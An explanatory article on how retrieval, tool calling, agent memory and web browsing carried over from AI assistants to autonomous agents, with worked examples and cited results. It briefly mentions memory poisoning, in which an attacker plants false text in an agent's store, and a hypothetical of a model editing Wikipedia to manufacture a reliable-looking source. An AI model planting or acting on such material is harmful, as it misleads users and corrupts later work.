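# How retrieval, tool-use and scaffolding techniques moved from AI assistants to autonomous agents

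## What assistants and agents have in common

An AI assistant answers questions or drafts text for a person, who reads the result and decides what to do with it. An AI agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, began as an assistant. OpenAI also offers programmers Codex, an agent that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Most people first met document search, web browsing, tool calling, code execution, multi-step research and source citations in assistants. Agents now rely on the same techniques, and both kinds of system run the same sort of model inside much the same software.

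### A model that only produces text

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training on a large amount of text fixes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The trained model takes in a passage and produces a likely continuation, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a chat, as the programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, the software sets out the conversation as a script with named speakers, and the model writes the next speaker's lines. The model keeps no record of the exchange, so each time the person writes again, the software sends the whole script back with the new message at the end.

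That script can't be longer than the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Michael Bolin (2026) notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the model's output counts toward this limit as well as its input.

A language model that can only generate text cannot handle many requests. Nathan Lambert gives two examples in *Tool Use and Function Calling*, a chapter of his textbook on training language models. The first is to say who the president is today, which may depend on a fact newer than the training data. The second is to rename the research papers in a downloads folder and move them to a different folder, which requires taking action on a computer rather than only writing text.

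Developers handle both with tool calls. A tool call is structured output in which a model names a function and its arguments for other software to run. The developer first adds to the context a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. If a person then asks about the weather in Paris, the model may output something like `get_weather(location="Paris")` instead of an answer. The software runs the function, adds the temperature to the context and calls the model again, which can now reply with the correct temperature. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for its Claude models, states that "The model never runs anything on its own." *Function calling*, OpenAI's equivalent guide, lists both fetching the weather and issuing a refund for a lost order as uses of this mechanism. The model's output for these two tasks differs by a few words, and the code that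 receives the call determines whether it looks up the weather or issues a refund.

Programmers call this layer the scaffold, or harness. It consists of the software and prompts around a model that determine what input the model gets, which tools it has and what happens next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies "scaffolding" to the tools and the code that connects them to the model, while *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, includes every fixed part outside the weights, including the written instructions. The broader definition is more useful for comparing assistants and agents, because a sentence in the instructions or a rule about permissions can distinguish the two just as a new tool can.

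### The agent loop

One tool call is enough for a question about the weather. Longer tasks need many, and for them the scaffold runs an agent loop, the repeated cycle in which a model picks an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. It fits in six lines:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + request
repeat at most max_steps times:
    output = model(context)
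    if output has no tool call: return output
    result = check_permission_and_run(output.tool_call)
    context = context + output + result
```

The model appears only in the third line, and the rest is ordinary programming. Willison reckons a simple version takes a few dozen lines, but says a good one takes much more work. Some of that work goes into the last line. Each pass makes the context longer, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls on a single request, enough to fill the context window. Codex therefore replaces the record with a shorter one once it passes a set length. Agents also commonly mix written reasoning with their tool calls. ReAct, a 2022 research paper, made this pattern well known.

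Despite its name, the loop also runs inside assistants. When a developer turns on Anthropic's hosted web search, Anthropic's servers run the loop. The model may search, read and search again several times before the developer's application receives an answer, and the user sees a single reply. Anthropic limits the number of passes, and the run pauses when it reaches that limit.

### One request, run twice

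A traveller wants to fly from Boston to Lisbon on 12 March. She could put this to an assistant or to an agent, and the developer of both might start them like this:

```
run("Find three flights from Boston to Lisbon on 12 March",
    tools = [search_flights], max_steps = 5)

run("Book the cheapest flight from Boston to Lisbon on 12 March",
    tools = [search_flights, book_flight], max_steps = 50)
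```

In the assistant's run, the model first calls `search_flights` with the two cities and the date. The scaffold queries a database of fares and adds the results, say eleven flights, to the context. The model then lists three flights with times and prices. This output contains no tool call, so the loop ends. The traveller reads the list and decides whether to buy a ticket on an airline's website.

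The agent's run starts with the same call and the same eleven results, but the model then calls `book_flight` with the number of the cheapest flight. The airline's system might reply that the fare is no longer available. That reply enters the context like any other result, and the model searches again and tries again to book. The loop ends when the system returns a booking reference and the model reports it.

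Both runs use the same six-line loop. The second has one more tool and a higher step limit, and nobody reads the search results before the agent buys a ticket. This last difference matters most, though it hardly shows in the code. Suppose the cheapest fare excludes luggage and involves an overnight wait at an airport. If the assistant listed that flight, the traveller would probably notice the drawbacks and pick another, whereas the agent would tell her about the flight only after buying the ticket.

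With one more setting, a developer can bring the person back in by making the scaffold stop before `book_flight` and wait for approval. The resulting system is somewhere between an assistant and an agent, and many other intermediate designs are possible. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In its running example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and the model, tools, computer and request are the same at every level. As operator, she plans the research herself, and the system suggests search terms or summarises a report when she asks. As consultant, she comments on a plan that the system drew up and is carrying out. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers choose the level of autonomy and that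 a more capable model does not determine it. Capability still limits which levels are sensible. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building effective agents*, warns that errors can compound when an agent works alone, and there are many more chances for this in a fifty-step run than in a five-step one.

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, read such settings directly from source code. They studied AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, in which one parameter controls how often an agent stops to consult a person: after every step, only when it is time to end, or never. Three raters inspected ten applications that use the framework. They put eight in the top category for actions, where the system can execute arbitrary code, and three in the top category for steps, where the exchange has no limit. They rated seven as never consulting the user.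 An application can be in the top category for both actions and steps and still consult its user throughout, as GPT-Academic, one of the ten, did.

Ten applications are a small sample, and source code does not show what an agent did when it ran. The raters also agreed much less about actions than about steps or human involvement, partly because developers can add their own tools to those the framework provides. This suggests that it is harder to tell from an agent's code what it may do than whether it stops to ask a human. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.30 for actions, 0.67 for steps and 0.65 for human involvement.

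Whether the flight search counts as an agent depends on the definition. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", which both the flight search and the booking run do. Anthropic requires the model to direct its own steps, and uses "workflow" for a system in which the developer's code sets the steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that an agent works "with little to no human oversight", a condition that only the booking run meets. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of evaluation tools, describes assistance as a human using the technology and keeping control of the process.

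Willison thought in September 2025 that developers had more or less agreed on what "agent" means. A year later, Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still found no standard definition. For tracing a technique from assistants to agents, oversight is a better dividing line than the loop, because a test based only on the loop would count many current chatbots as agents.

### Interfaces, designs and trained skills

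An agent may reuse an interface, a design or a trained skill from an assistant, and these take very different amounts of work to copy.

An interface is a format that specifies a tool's name (such as `search_flights`), the arguments it takes and the structure of its reply. A developer who wrote one for an assistant can connect it to an agent within hours, and so can a competitor who reads the public documentation.

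A design is a way of arranging the work, such as searching, reading the results and searching again with better terms. Developers can learn a design from a blog post that contains no code, but they still have to decide how many results the system should read and when it should stop. Choices that worked for a thirty-second answer may not work for a three-hour run.

Knowing when to search is a trained skill, stored in a model's weights. A model that searches for every question is slow and expensive, and one that never searches will confidently give out-of-date answers. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, sort the methods of producing such behaviour into three groups. Developers can prompt a model without changing its weights, which is flexible but tends to break down on long tasks. They can train it on examples of good tool use, which puts the format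 and the basic choice of tools into the weights. Or they can use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries a task and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score higher. Hu and colleagues write that RL research aims, among other things, to improve how a model chooses between calling a tool and answering from its own knowledge. In Lambert's account of the method, the model works through a whole series of calls and results before the run receives a single score, so nobody has to label each search as wise or wasteful.

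No one can reproduce the result of that training from a manual, so a company without the weights must pay for access to the model or train its own. A company that has the weights can run the same model in an agent, and the search skills it learned for chatbot users carry over without further training.

In practice, interface and skill are hard to separate, because a model learns a skill through a particular interface. Anthropic publishes formats for common tools such as a command line and a text editor, and advises developers to use them instead of their own equivalents. It trained its models on thousands of successful runs with those exact formats, and the company says the models call these tools more reliably than custom equivalents and recover from errors better.

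Lambert, in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, a lecture to accompany the textbook, gives figures for a stronger case, from an NVIDIA project called Polar. NVIDIA's researchers applied the same RL method to the same model on the same tasks through two different scaffolds, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for a model to repair. The score rose from 34.6 to 35.2 through Qwen Code, a scaffold the model already handled fluently, and from 3.8 to 26.4 through Codex, which was unfamiliar to it. The model could already repair software before this training, and connecting it to Codex was easy, but it could use very little of its skill there until RL taught it how to work in that scaffold. Even after training, it scored lower in Codex than it had in Qwen Code at the start. This is one model on one benchmark, but other developers act as if the problem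 were general. Lambert reports that the makers of Kimi K3, a model released in July 2026, train it across several scaffolds because a single fixed one can cause a model to overfit.

The distinction between interfaces and trained skill bears on whether tools built for people mainly end up as parts of agents. If interfaces are most of what carries over, chatbots saved the builders of agents some weeks of work on formats they would soon have written anyway. If trained skill carries over, a company that trains its assistant to search better improves its agents in the same training run, even if no one there had agents in mind. Improvements to agents can also benefit assistants. A flight search that agents call is still available to travellers, so finding a tool inside an agent does not show that agents use it more than people do.

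## Retrieval: from answering questions to agent memory

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds relevant documents and places them in the context window before a model answers. With RAG, a company can build an assistant that answers staff questions about travel policy without training a model on the policy. When the policy changes, someone replaces the document, and later answers draw on the new version. Agents search documents in the same way, but many also search a record of their own past work, so developers had to add ways to write to that record, correct it and clear it out.

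### How RAG works

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their document store was a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words each.

A small neural network called an encoder then turned every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors even when they share few words. A second encoder does the same for each question. To compare a question with a passage, the system multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. This total, called the inner product, is higher for closer matches. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question's vector is (1.0, 0.5), a passage at (1.5, 1.0) scores 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0, and a passage at (0.9, 0.5) scores 0.9 +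 0.25 = 1.15.

The system keeps the few passages with the highest scores (five or ten during training) and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so scores of 2.0 and 1.15 become weights of about 0.7 and 0.3. A language model then reads the question together with each passage, and the system combines the results:

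```
p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) × p(y|x,z)
```

Here x is the question, y is an answer and z is a passage. The term p(z|x) is the passage's weight, and p(y|x,z) is the probability that the model gives answer y after reading that passage. The sum runs over the passages the system kept.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. The passage with weight 0.7 describes that bridge, and a model that reads it gives the right year with probability 0.9. The passage with weight 0.3 describes a different bridge, and a model that reads it gives the right year with probability 0.2. The probability of the right answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If the encoders had given the first passage a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, this probability would have been 0.83.

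This dependence on the weights also makes the system trainable. Lewis and colleagues trained it to raise the probability of known correct answers, which pushed the question encoder towards passages that helped. This stage needed no labels for useful passages, although the encoders came from an earlier system that was trained with such labels. The researchers left the passage encoder unchanged because changing it would have meant recomputing 21 million vectors.

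On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, RAG gave exactly the expected answer 44.5% of the time. T5-11B, a much larger model that answered from its weights alone, scored 34.5%, and an earlier system that copied its answers out of retrieved passages scored 41.5%. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, RAG was still right in 11.8% of cases, because the model could combine partial clues with what it had learned in training. Lewis and colleagues showed that they could update the system's knowledge by swapping in a different copy of Wikipedia.

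Most current systems leave out the weighted sum. They put the question and all the best passages into the context window and generate one answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li et al., 2026) describes this as the default. The method works with any model that accepts a long enough prompt. The earlier steps are much as they were in 2020.

### When the model runs the search

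A basic RAG system searches once and then answers, so it can't recover from a poor first search. This is a problem for questions with several parts. For example, to find out where a bridge's architect studied, the system first has to learn the architect's name, and a search based on the original question may not return a page about the architect.

In agentic RAG, search becomes a tool that the model calls inside the agent loop. In *SoK*, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) define such a system as one that chooses at each step whether to retrieve, reason, use another tool or stop. A fixed workflow can also search several times, but Tang and colleagues call a system agentic only if the model chooses at run time whether to search, what to search for and how often.

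*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent of this kind with a fixed pipeline. The pipeline had separate components to decide whether a question needed a search, rewrite the question, retrieve passages and re-rank them. The agent had a single search tool that it could use any number of times. The tests covered finance questions, general questions, factual claims to check against Wikipedia, and a forum about English grammar.

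The agent did better at writing queries. The pipeline always replaced the question with a short invented answer, because an answer tends to resemble the passages more than a question does. The agent could rewrite the question in any way or leave it alone. The researchers scored the results from 0 to 100, giving higher scores when relevant documents appeared near the top of the first ten. The agent averaged 55.6, the pipeline 52.8, and searches with the original question 50.3. Most of the agent's advantage over the pipeline came from the general questions, where it scored 51.7 to the pipeline's 43.9.

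The agent did worse than the pipeline at picking out the best results. The pipeline's re-ranker is a small model that sorts the 20 best candidates by relevance to the question. With rewriting and re-ranking, the pipeline scored 49.5 across the finance and grammar collections, while the agent scored 43.9. The agent could have made up for the missing re-ranker by searching again, but it ran a second search only about 10% of the time, and on average 53% of the documents from that search were repeats from the first.

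The agent was also inconsistent at deciding whether to search at all. It was almost perfect on finance and grammar, where it is easy to tell whether a question belongs to the subject. On factual claims, which can be about anything, it scored 64.6 on a combined measure of missed and unnecessary searches. The pipeline scored 87.9, and a system that searched every time would have scored 66.7.

On average, the agent used 3.3 times as many input tokens as the pipeline, 1.9 times as many output tokens and 1.5 times as much time. For a search over a well-defined collection, that is a lot of extra computation and time for slightly better queries. Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest giving the agent a re-ranker, which would combine the strengths of both designs. Their agent followed a written prompt, so the results may not hold for models trained through reinforcement learning to search.

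More searching can also make answers worse. Adaptive-RAG is a system that chooses one of three routes for each question. Tang and colleagues report that it took 0.35 seconds to answer without searching, 3.08 seconds with a single search and 27.18 seconds with several rounds of searching. For questions that needed only one search, using several rounds took about nine times as long and lowered the answer score by 3.7 points.

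### Plain file search in coding agents

Coding agents often don't need a vector index to search a project. An agent that runs commands on a user's computer can use `grep`, a standard program that lists every line containing a given string. Some coding agents rely on this kind of plain file search, while other programming tools use a vector index.

Exact matching suits code because small differences in a name matter. Suppose an agent changes a function called `parse_fare_v2` and needs to find every line that uses it. Vector search might return passages about fares in general, or an older function called `parse_fare`, whose vector is almost the same. A search for the exact name returns only the lines that contain it. Tang and colleagues write that keyword search is often the safer choice for identifiers, proper names and code. They also cite a study in which BM25, a long-established keyword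 method, beat three popular vector-based retrievers at supplying text to language models.

Plain file search also needs no index, because tools like `grep` read the files as they are now. A coding agent changes files as it works, so a vector index goes out of date. After each edit, the software would have to compute new vectors for the changed files, or the agent might retrieve code that no longer exists.

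Exact search misses code that uses different words from the query. An agent that searches for "refund" will miss a function called `reverse_charge`. A system that searches only once can't recover from this, but an agent can read the results, guess another word and try again. Whether this takes less work than maintaining an index depends on how many guesses the agent needs. Tang and colleagues describe AIRCoder, a retriever designed to find related code that shares few words, which also considers a project's structure and which parts depend on one another.

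### A store that the agent writes

In all these systems, an agent can search its document index but cannot change it. Tang and colleagues found the same in the agentic RAG systems they examined. One of those systems, Search-R1, was trained with reinforcement learning to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

Agent memory is a store that an agent writes to and reads from across steps or sessions. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) divides its operation into formation, evolution and retrieval. Formation selects what to record from tool results, plans and feedback. Evolution integrates new material with old, for example by merging duplicates, resolving contradictions or discarding entries of little use. Retrieval finds what matters for the current step. Basic RAG needs only retrieval, because people select and update the material it searches. When that material is Wikipedia,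 for example, editors decide what deserves an article and correct it when the facts change.

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) described an early and influential memory design in *Generative Agents*. They filled a small simulated town with 25 characters, each controlled by the model then behind ChatGPT. They presented the memory system as an extension of earlier work that had given language models a fixed knowledge base to search. Each character had a memory stream, a list of everything it had observed, written in plain sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty". The whole list would not fit in the context window, so the software scored every entry and passed the highest-scoring ones to the model.

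The score has three parts:

- Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the memory.
- Importance is a number from 1 to 10, which the language model assigns when the memory enters the list. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking someone out on a date got an 8.
- Relevance is the similarity between the memory's vector and the vector of the current situation, much as in RAG.

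The software rescales the recency, importance and similarity scores so that the lowest value of each in the list becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds the three together. Suppose a student is discussing an upcoming chemistry test, and her memory stream has three entries. She ate breakfast an hour ago (importance 1, similarity 0.2). Her teacher explained what the test would cover 48 hours ago (importance 5, similarity 0.8). She broke up with her boyfriend 100 hours ago (importance 9, similarity 0.1).

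| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 1.14 |
| Teacher's explanation | 0.46 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| Break-up | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The combined score ranks the teacher's explanation first, whereas recency alone would have put breakfast first and importance alone would have put the break-up first. Recency and importance are of little use for searching an encyclopedia, since when someone last read an article has little to do with whether it answers a question.

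The characters also used old memories to write new ones, which Park and colleagues call reflections. When the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the software gave the model the 100 latest entries and asked what questions it could answer from them. It then retrieved memories for each question and had the model draw conclusions, citing the supporting entries by number. In one example, the model had to choose someone for a character named Klaus to spend an hour with. Using only raw observations, it chose the neighbour he met most often, though the two barely spoke. When it also had reflections, it chose a fellow researcher who shared his interests.

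The characters behaved less believably when Park and colleagues restricted their access to memory, reflection or planning. The full system's most common mistakes included failing to retrieve the right memory and adding invented details to real ones. The software never removed anything from the list. After someone filled the refrigerator, the entry describing it as empty remained, and only a lower recency score made it less likely to be retrieved.

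In the simulation, ordinary code selected what entered the context. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders et al., 2023) gave much of that job to the model. The idea came from operating systems, which move data between a computer's limited working memory and its much larger disk. MemGPT's context window holds fixed instructions, a block of notes and the most recent messages. A complete record of past messages and a database for longer texts are kept outside it. The model can use tool calls to edit its notes, save text to the database and search either store.

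When the context is about 70% full, the software inserts a warning so the model can save anything important. When it is full, the software replaces a batch of old messages with a summary. The removed messages stay in the complete record, where the model can find them later. If a user says she has moved from Boston to Chicago, the model can update the city in its notes, so the next conversation starts with the right one.

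Packer and colleagues tested this with questions about earlier conversations between two people. GPT-4 answered 32.1% of them correctly on its own and 92.5% with MemGPT. But on its own, GPT-4 saw only a summary of the earlier conversations, which may have dropped the detail a question asked about, while MemGPT could search every message. The five earlier conversations had about a dozen messages each, roughly 60 in all, and the researchers estimated that GPT-4's context window could hold about 140. They could have given GPT-4 the whole history but did not test this, so it is hard to say how much the memory system itself contributed.

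### Why an agent's log is hard to search

Similarity search works well on an encyclopedia because its articles cover different subjects and editors keep them up to date. The five passages closest to a question often complement one another. But an agent's log is repetitive and contains old facts alongside new ones.

A search of an agent's memory can return relevant entries and still miss the one the agent needs. Suppose an agent has booked 30 flights for the same traveller. Most of its log entries record that it reserved an aisle seat, but a recent one records that she now wants a window seat. Before the next booking, the agent searches the log for her seat preference and retrieves the five closest entries. All five might be about aisle seats, because those entries are nearly identical and match the query equally well.

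Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory*, identify this as the main mismatch between RAG and agent memory. They add that repeated summarising can make it worse, since it tends to preserve what the entries have in common and blur the details that set them apart. Their system, xMemory, splits the log into short episodes, extracts individual facts, preferences and changes from each, and then groups related items. In the flight example, the new seat preference would become a separate item linked to the original conversation.

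As the log grows, the software splits groups that become too large or too mixed and merges those that are too small. To answer a question, xMemory first selects groups and items that contain different information, so that near-duplicates don't crowd out other material. It adds passages from the original conversation only if they reduce the answering model's uncertainty, which it measures from the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.

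Hu, Zhu and colleagues tested xMemory on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations with questions about their content. The conversations average about 300 turns and 18,000 tokens. The table gives results for two models, scored by how much the words of their answers overlap with those of the expected answers. Nemori is another memory system that organises the log before searching it.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: score | Qwen3-8B: tokens per question | GPT-5 nano: score | GPT-5 nano: tokens per question |
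|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 33.5 | 18,536 | 38.4 | 18,544 |
| Similarity search | 36.5 | 8,633 | 38.9 | 7,531 |
| Nemori | 40.9 | 7,755 | 48.2 | 9,155 |
| xMemory | 44.0 | 4,711 | 50.0 | 6,581 |

Unlike MemGPT's, this comparison also tested the models with the whole history in view, and both did slightly worse than with plain similarity search. That may not hold for larger models. Tang and colleagues report that on benchmarks of document questions, models that read all the material beat retrieval by 3.6% to 13.1% on average, at a much higher cost. When a history fits in the context window, as LoCoMo's do, the case for a memory system depends on cost and on how well the model uses a long text.

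Further tests suggest that much of xMemory's advantage comes from how it writes and maintains the store. With Qwen3-8B, basic similarity search over the reorganised store scored 40.8, which was more than half of the full system's gain over searching the raw log. When the researchers stopped the software from splitting and merging groups, the full system's score fell from 44.0 to 38.6. Trimming the text after an ordinary similarity search saved tokens but lowered the score from 36.5 to 34.6, apparently because it broke up evidence that belonged together.

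A weak model may also organise a memory store badly. *CLAG* (Roh, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested several memory systems with very small models. On LoCoMo with Qwen3-0.6B, MemoryOS scored 4.3, while plain RAG scored 12.9. Hu, Zhu and colleagues found that MemoryOS scored slightly below similarity search with two models of about 8 billion parameters, but well above it with GPT-5 nano (46.5 to 38.9). In both studies, the same model organised the memory and answered the questions. MemoryOS probably did better with GPT-5 nano because the stronger model made fewer mistakes when it wrote to the store.

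CLAG is designed to contain such mistakes. It sorts memories into clusters by topic, and when a new memory arrives, the model may revise only related memories in the same cluster. Then a bad revision to a note about hotels can't damage the notes about flights. With Qwen3-0.6B, CLAG scored 21.0 on LoCoMo. It took 514 milliseconds to answer a question, compared with 290 for plain RAG and almost 18 seconds for GAM, a more elaborate memory system.

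All these tests consist of questions about a stored history, like those a person might ask a chatbot about last month's conversation. An agent has to use its memory to act, so a better score on LoCoMo does not establish that it would, for example, book the right seat.

### What agents kept and what developers rebuilt

Roh and colleagues write that developers have "repurposed" retrieval into memory for agents, and the way these systems read from memory supports this. Generative Agents, xMemory and CLAG all turn text into vectors, compare the vectors with a query and put the best matches in the context window. Some trained parts also carried over unchanged. Hu, Zhu and colleagues searched conversation histories with OpenAI's `text-embedding-3-small`, the same encoder Ferrazzi and colleagues used to search documents. A developer with a working document search therefore already has the encoder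 and ranking code for a basic agent memory.

RAG had no method for writing memories, so developers had to build one. They had to decide what to record, when a new fact should replace an old one, and how to keep repeated entries from crowding search results. Park and colleagues kept every entry and relied on scoring to choose which to retrieve, Packer and colleagues let the model edit its own notes, and Hu, Zhu and colleagues had software regroup the entries as the log grew. Deletion is fairly uncommon. MemGPT, for example, removes old messages from the context window but stores them indefinitely, and xMemory keeps links to the original conversation.

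Writing to memory also makes errors last longer. If a document search returns the wrong passage, it may spoil one answer, but the documents don't change. If an agent records a false conclusion, later searches can retrieve it, and the model may base further conclusions on it. Mishra and colleagues count such compounding errors among the main risks of agentic retrieval, along with memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets false or harmful text into the store. The reflections in Generative Agents link to the memories they were based on, so a developer who finds a false reflection can at least trace where it came from.

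## Web browsing: from finding sources to operating a computer

An assistant with a web browser can look up facts that aren't in its document store. If it can also click buttons and type, it can order groceries or file an expense claim. OpenAI's WebGPT, a research system from December 2021, could use its browser only to read. Several companies now offer agents that operate a whole desktop from screenshots. Controlling a screen requires skills that WebGPT didn't need, although the two can look like early and late stages of one technology.

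### WebGPT's text-only browser

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to answer questions using the web. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. WebGPT sent its queries to Bing, whereas the RAG system of the year before had searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia with its own encoders. The researchers could therefore leave the search engine unchanged and train the model to use it.

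At each step, the model receives a written summary of its situation, including the question and the text at its current position on the page. It must reply with one command:

| Command | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Search, with a query | Shows a page of Bing results |
| Click, with a link's ID | Opens the linked page |
| Find in page, with some text | Scrolls to the next place where the text occurs |
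| Scroll up, scroll down, top, back | Moves within the page or returns to the previous one |
| Quote, with some text | Saves the passage as a reference |
| End | Stops browsing and moves to the answer, or skips the question |

If someone asks why sunsets are red, the model might search for the question, click the third result, find the word "scattering", quote two sentences and end. After each command, the software writes a new summary and gives it to the model in a fresh context. By the time the model quotes the page, it can no longer see the search results, except for anything the summary includes. The agent loop described earlier instead adds every result to the context. Using a fresh context each time kept the input short, which mattered because GPT-3's context window held only about 2,000 tokens.

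When browsing ends, the model receives the question and its saved quotations and writes an answer. In the tests, it could issue up to 100 commands while browsing.

### How the researchers trained it

GPT-3 could not produce commands in the right format, so Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions in a graphical version of the browser. This version showed essentially the same information as the model's text version and allowed the same actions. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the people's commands.

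Imitation alone was unlikely to take the model far beyond its teachers. The researchers therefore also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in each of which a person chose the better of two answers to the same question. They used around 16,000 of these to train a reward model, a second model that gives an answer a score. The gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one answer to the other:

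```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(score of A - score of B))
```

A gap of one point means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

The team used these scores for reinforcement learning and also tried best-of-64 sampling, in which the model researched and answered the question 64 times and the software returned the highest-scoring answer. Sampling requires no further training of the model, but it multiplies the computation needed for each answer.

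People preferred the largest model's answers, produced with best-of-64 sampling, to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the most upvoted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The Reddit comparison left out references so that the answers would look more alike.

Sampling helped much more than reinforcement learning. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. Using both was little better than sampling alone. One of several reasons Nakano and colleagues suggest is that the model can't predict which websites will be useful, but with 64 attempts it can visit many, and the reward model can then evaluate what it found.

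The win over the demonstrators therefore depended on having 64 attempts. Combining the 56% and 68% figures on the reward model's scale suggests that a single attempt by the imitation model would have won only about 37% of comparisons with the demonstrators. This estimate is rough because people's preferences may be less consistent than the calculation assumes. The results also concern answers more than browsing. During reinforcement learning, the researchers found that the writing stage accounted for slightly more of the variation in scores than the browsing stage, though writing took far fewer steps.

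Best-of-64 sampling is hard to reuse in an agent that does things like book flights, since it can't book 64 and keep the best one. WebGPT could only send queries and follow existing links, so its 63 discarded attempts had no effects to undo. An agent whose actions do have effects must either choose well before it acts or practise where its mistakes have no real consequences.

### From reading pages to filling in forms

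Chatbots with web access reached the public in 2023. Microsoft added one to Bing in February, and OpenAI announced a browser for ChatGPT in March. In both, the model received text from search results and web pages. The first ChatGPT browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, so a bad search left little to undo.

An agent that fills in forms needs commands for typing and pressing buttons, but it doesn't need an image of the screen. Many such agents work from a text version of the page in which every link, field and button has a number. The model might receive the line `[14] button: Place order` and reply with `click 14`. WebGPT used an almost identical command to open links, but here the command makes a purchase. A shop may let the customer cancel an order, but other actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

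Nakano and colleagues kept forms out of WebGPT's browser, noting that a model with access to them could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source. Other researchers had trained models to operate web pages, including filling in forms, before WebGPT, as in the 2017 project World of Bits.

### Control from screenshots

Computer use means operating a graphical interface by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. Anthropic released a test version for developers in October 2024 with its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scaffold sends the model a screenshot. The model calculates how many pixels across and down to move the cursor, then outputs an action such as `click(x=812, y=440)`. The scaffold performs the click and takes another screenshot.

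This gives the model access to almost any program on the machine, including programs whose developers never provided a way for other software to control them. When Willison tried the system, it compiled and ran a C program, installed a missing software package and queried his blog's database through a web page. But it also filled a Sudoku grid with invalid numbers.

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes the released model as slow and often wrong. The model could not drag or zoom, and it could miss brief notifications because it received separate screenshots rather than video. Its mistakes could also be irreversible. While Anthropic's staff were filming a demonstration, the model clicked a button that stopped a long screen recording, and they lost all the footage.

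OpenAI released Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, in January 2025. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the underlying model, which combines GPT-4o's image understanding with reasoning developed through reinforcement learning. The model works from current and past screenshots in its context. It can click, scroll and type until it decides that the task is finished or that it needs the user's input.

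OpenAI dealt with irreversible actions mainly by involving the user, which put Operator between an assistant and an autonomous agent. OpenAI trained the model to ask for confirmation before submitting an order or sending an email, and to decline some tasks, such as bank transactions. On email sites, the user had to watch Operator work.

Operator's reliability varied widely with the website and the wording of the request. In OpenAI's trials, it created a shopping list in a to-do app in all ten attempts and found a suitable house on a property site in three of ten. It succeeded in three of ten attempts to find a concert hall for a whole day, and in eight of ten when the user gave exact hours and mentioned the site's search filters. OpenAI later folded Operator into ChatGPT agent, which also does research.

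### Did browsers lead to computer use?

Anthropic's history counts against the idea that computer use grew out of browsers that found sources for answers, because the company did not build such a browser first and then extend it. Jackson (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer*, reports that the computer-use release was the first Anthropic model able to browse the web. The company trained it on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. In explaining how it developed computer use, Anthropic credits its earlier work on tool use and image understanding and doesn't mention browsing.

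OpenAI's case is less clear because it had built both WebGPT and a browser for ChatGPT before Operator. When it announced Operator, OpenAI credited advances in vision, reasoning and reinforcement learning and did not mention WebGPT. But launch announcements aren't complete histories, and engineers may well have reused ideas or code that OpenAI never described.

The two kinds of system do share some parts. Both run a model in a loop, and the model must turn a request into steps and judge when it has finished. A tool call can contain either a search query or screen coordinates, so developers could keep that format too. Anthropic was surprised by how quickly the model generalised from the few programs it was trained on to others, which suggests that it had already learned much of the necessary planning.

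Developers had to add the ability to find things on a screen. WebGPT selected a link by its ID, and the software always opened the right page. A model working from a screenshot has to recognise the link and give its exact position. Anthropic describes training its model to count pixels accurately as critical, because without that training the model struggled to give mouse commands.

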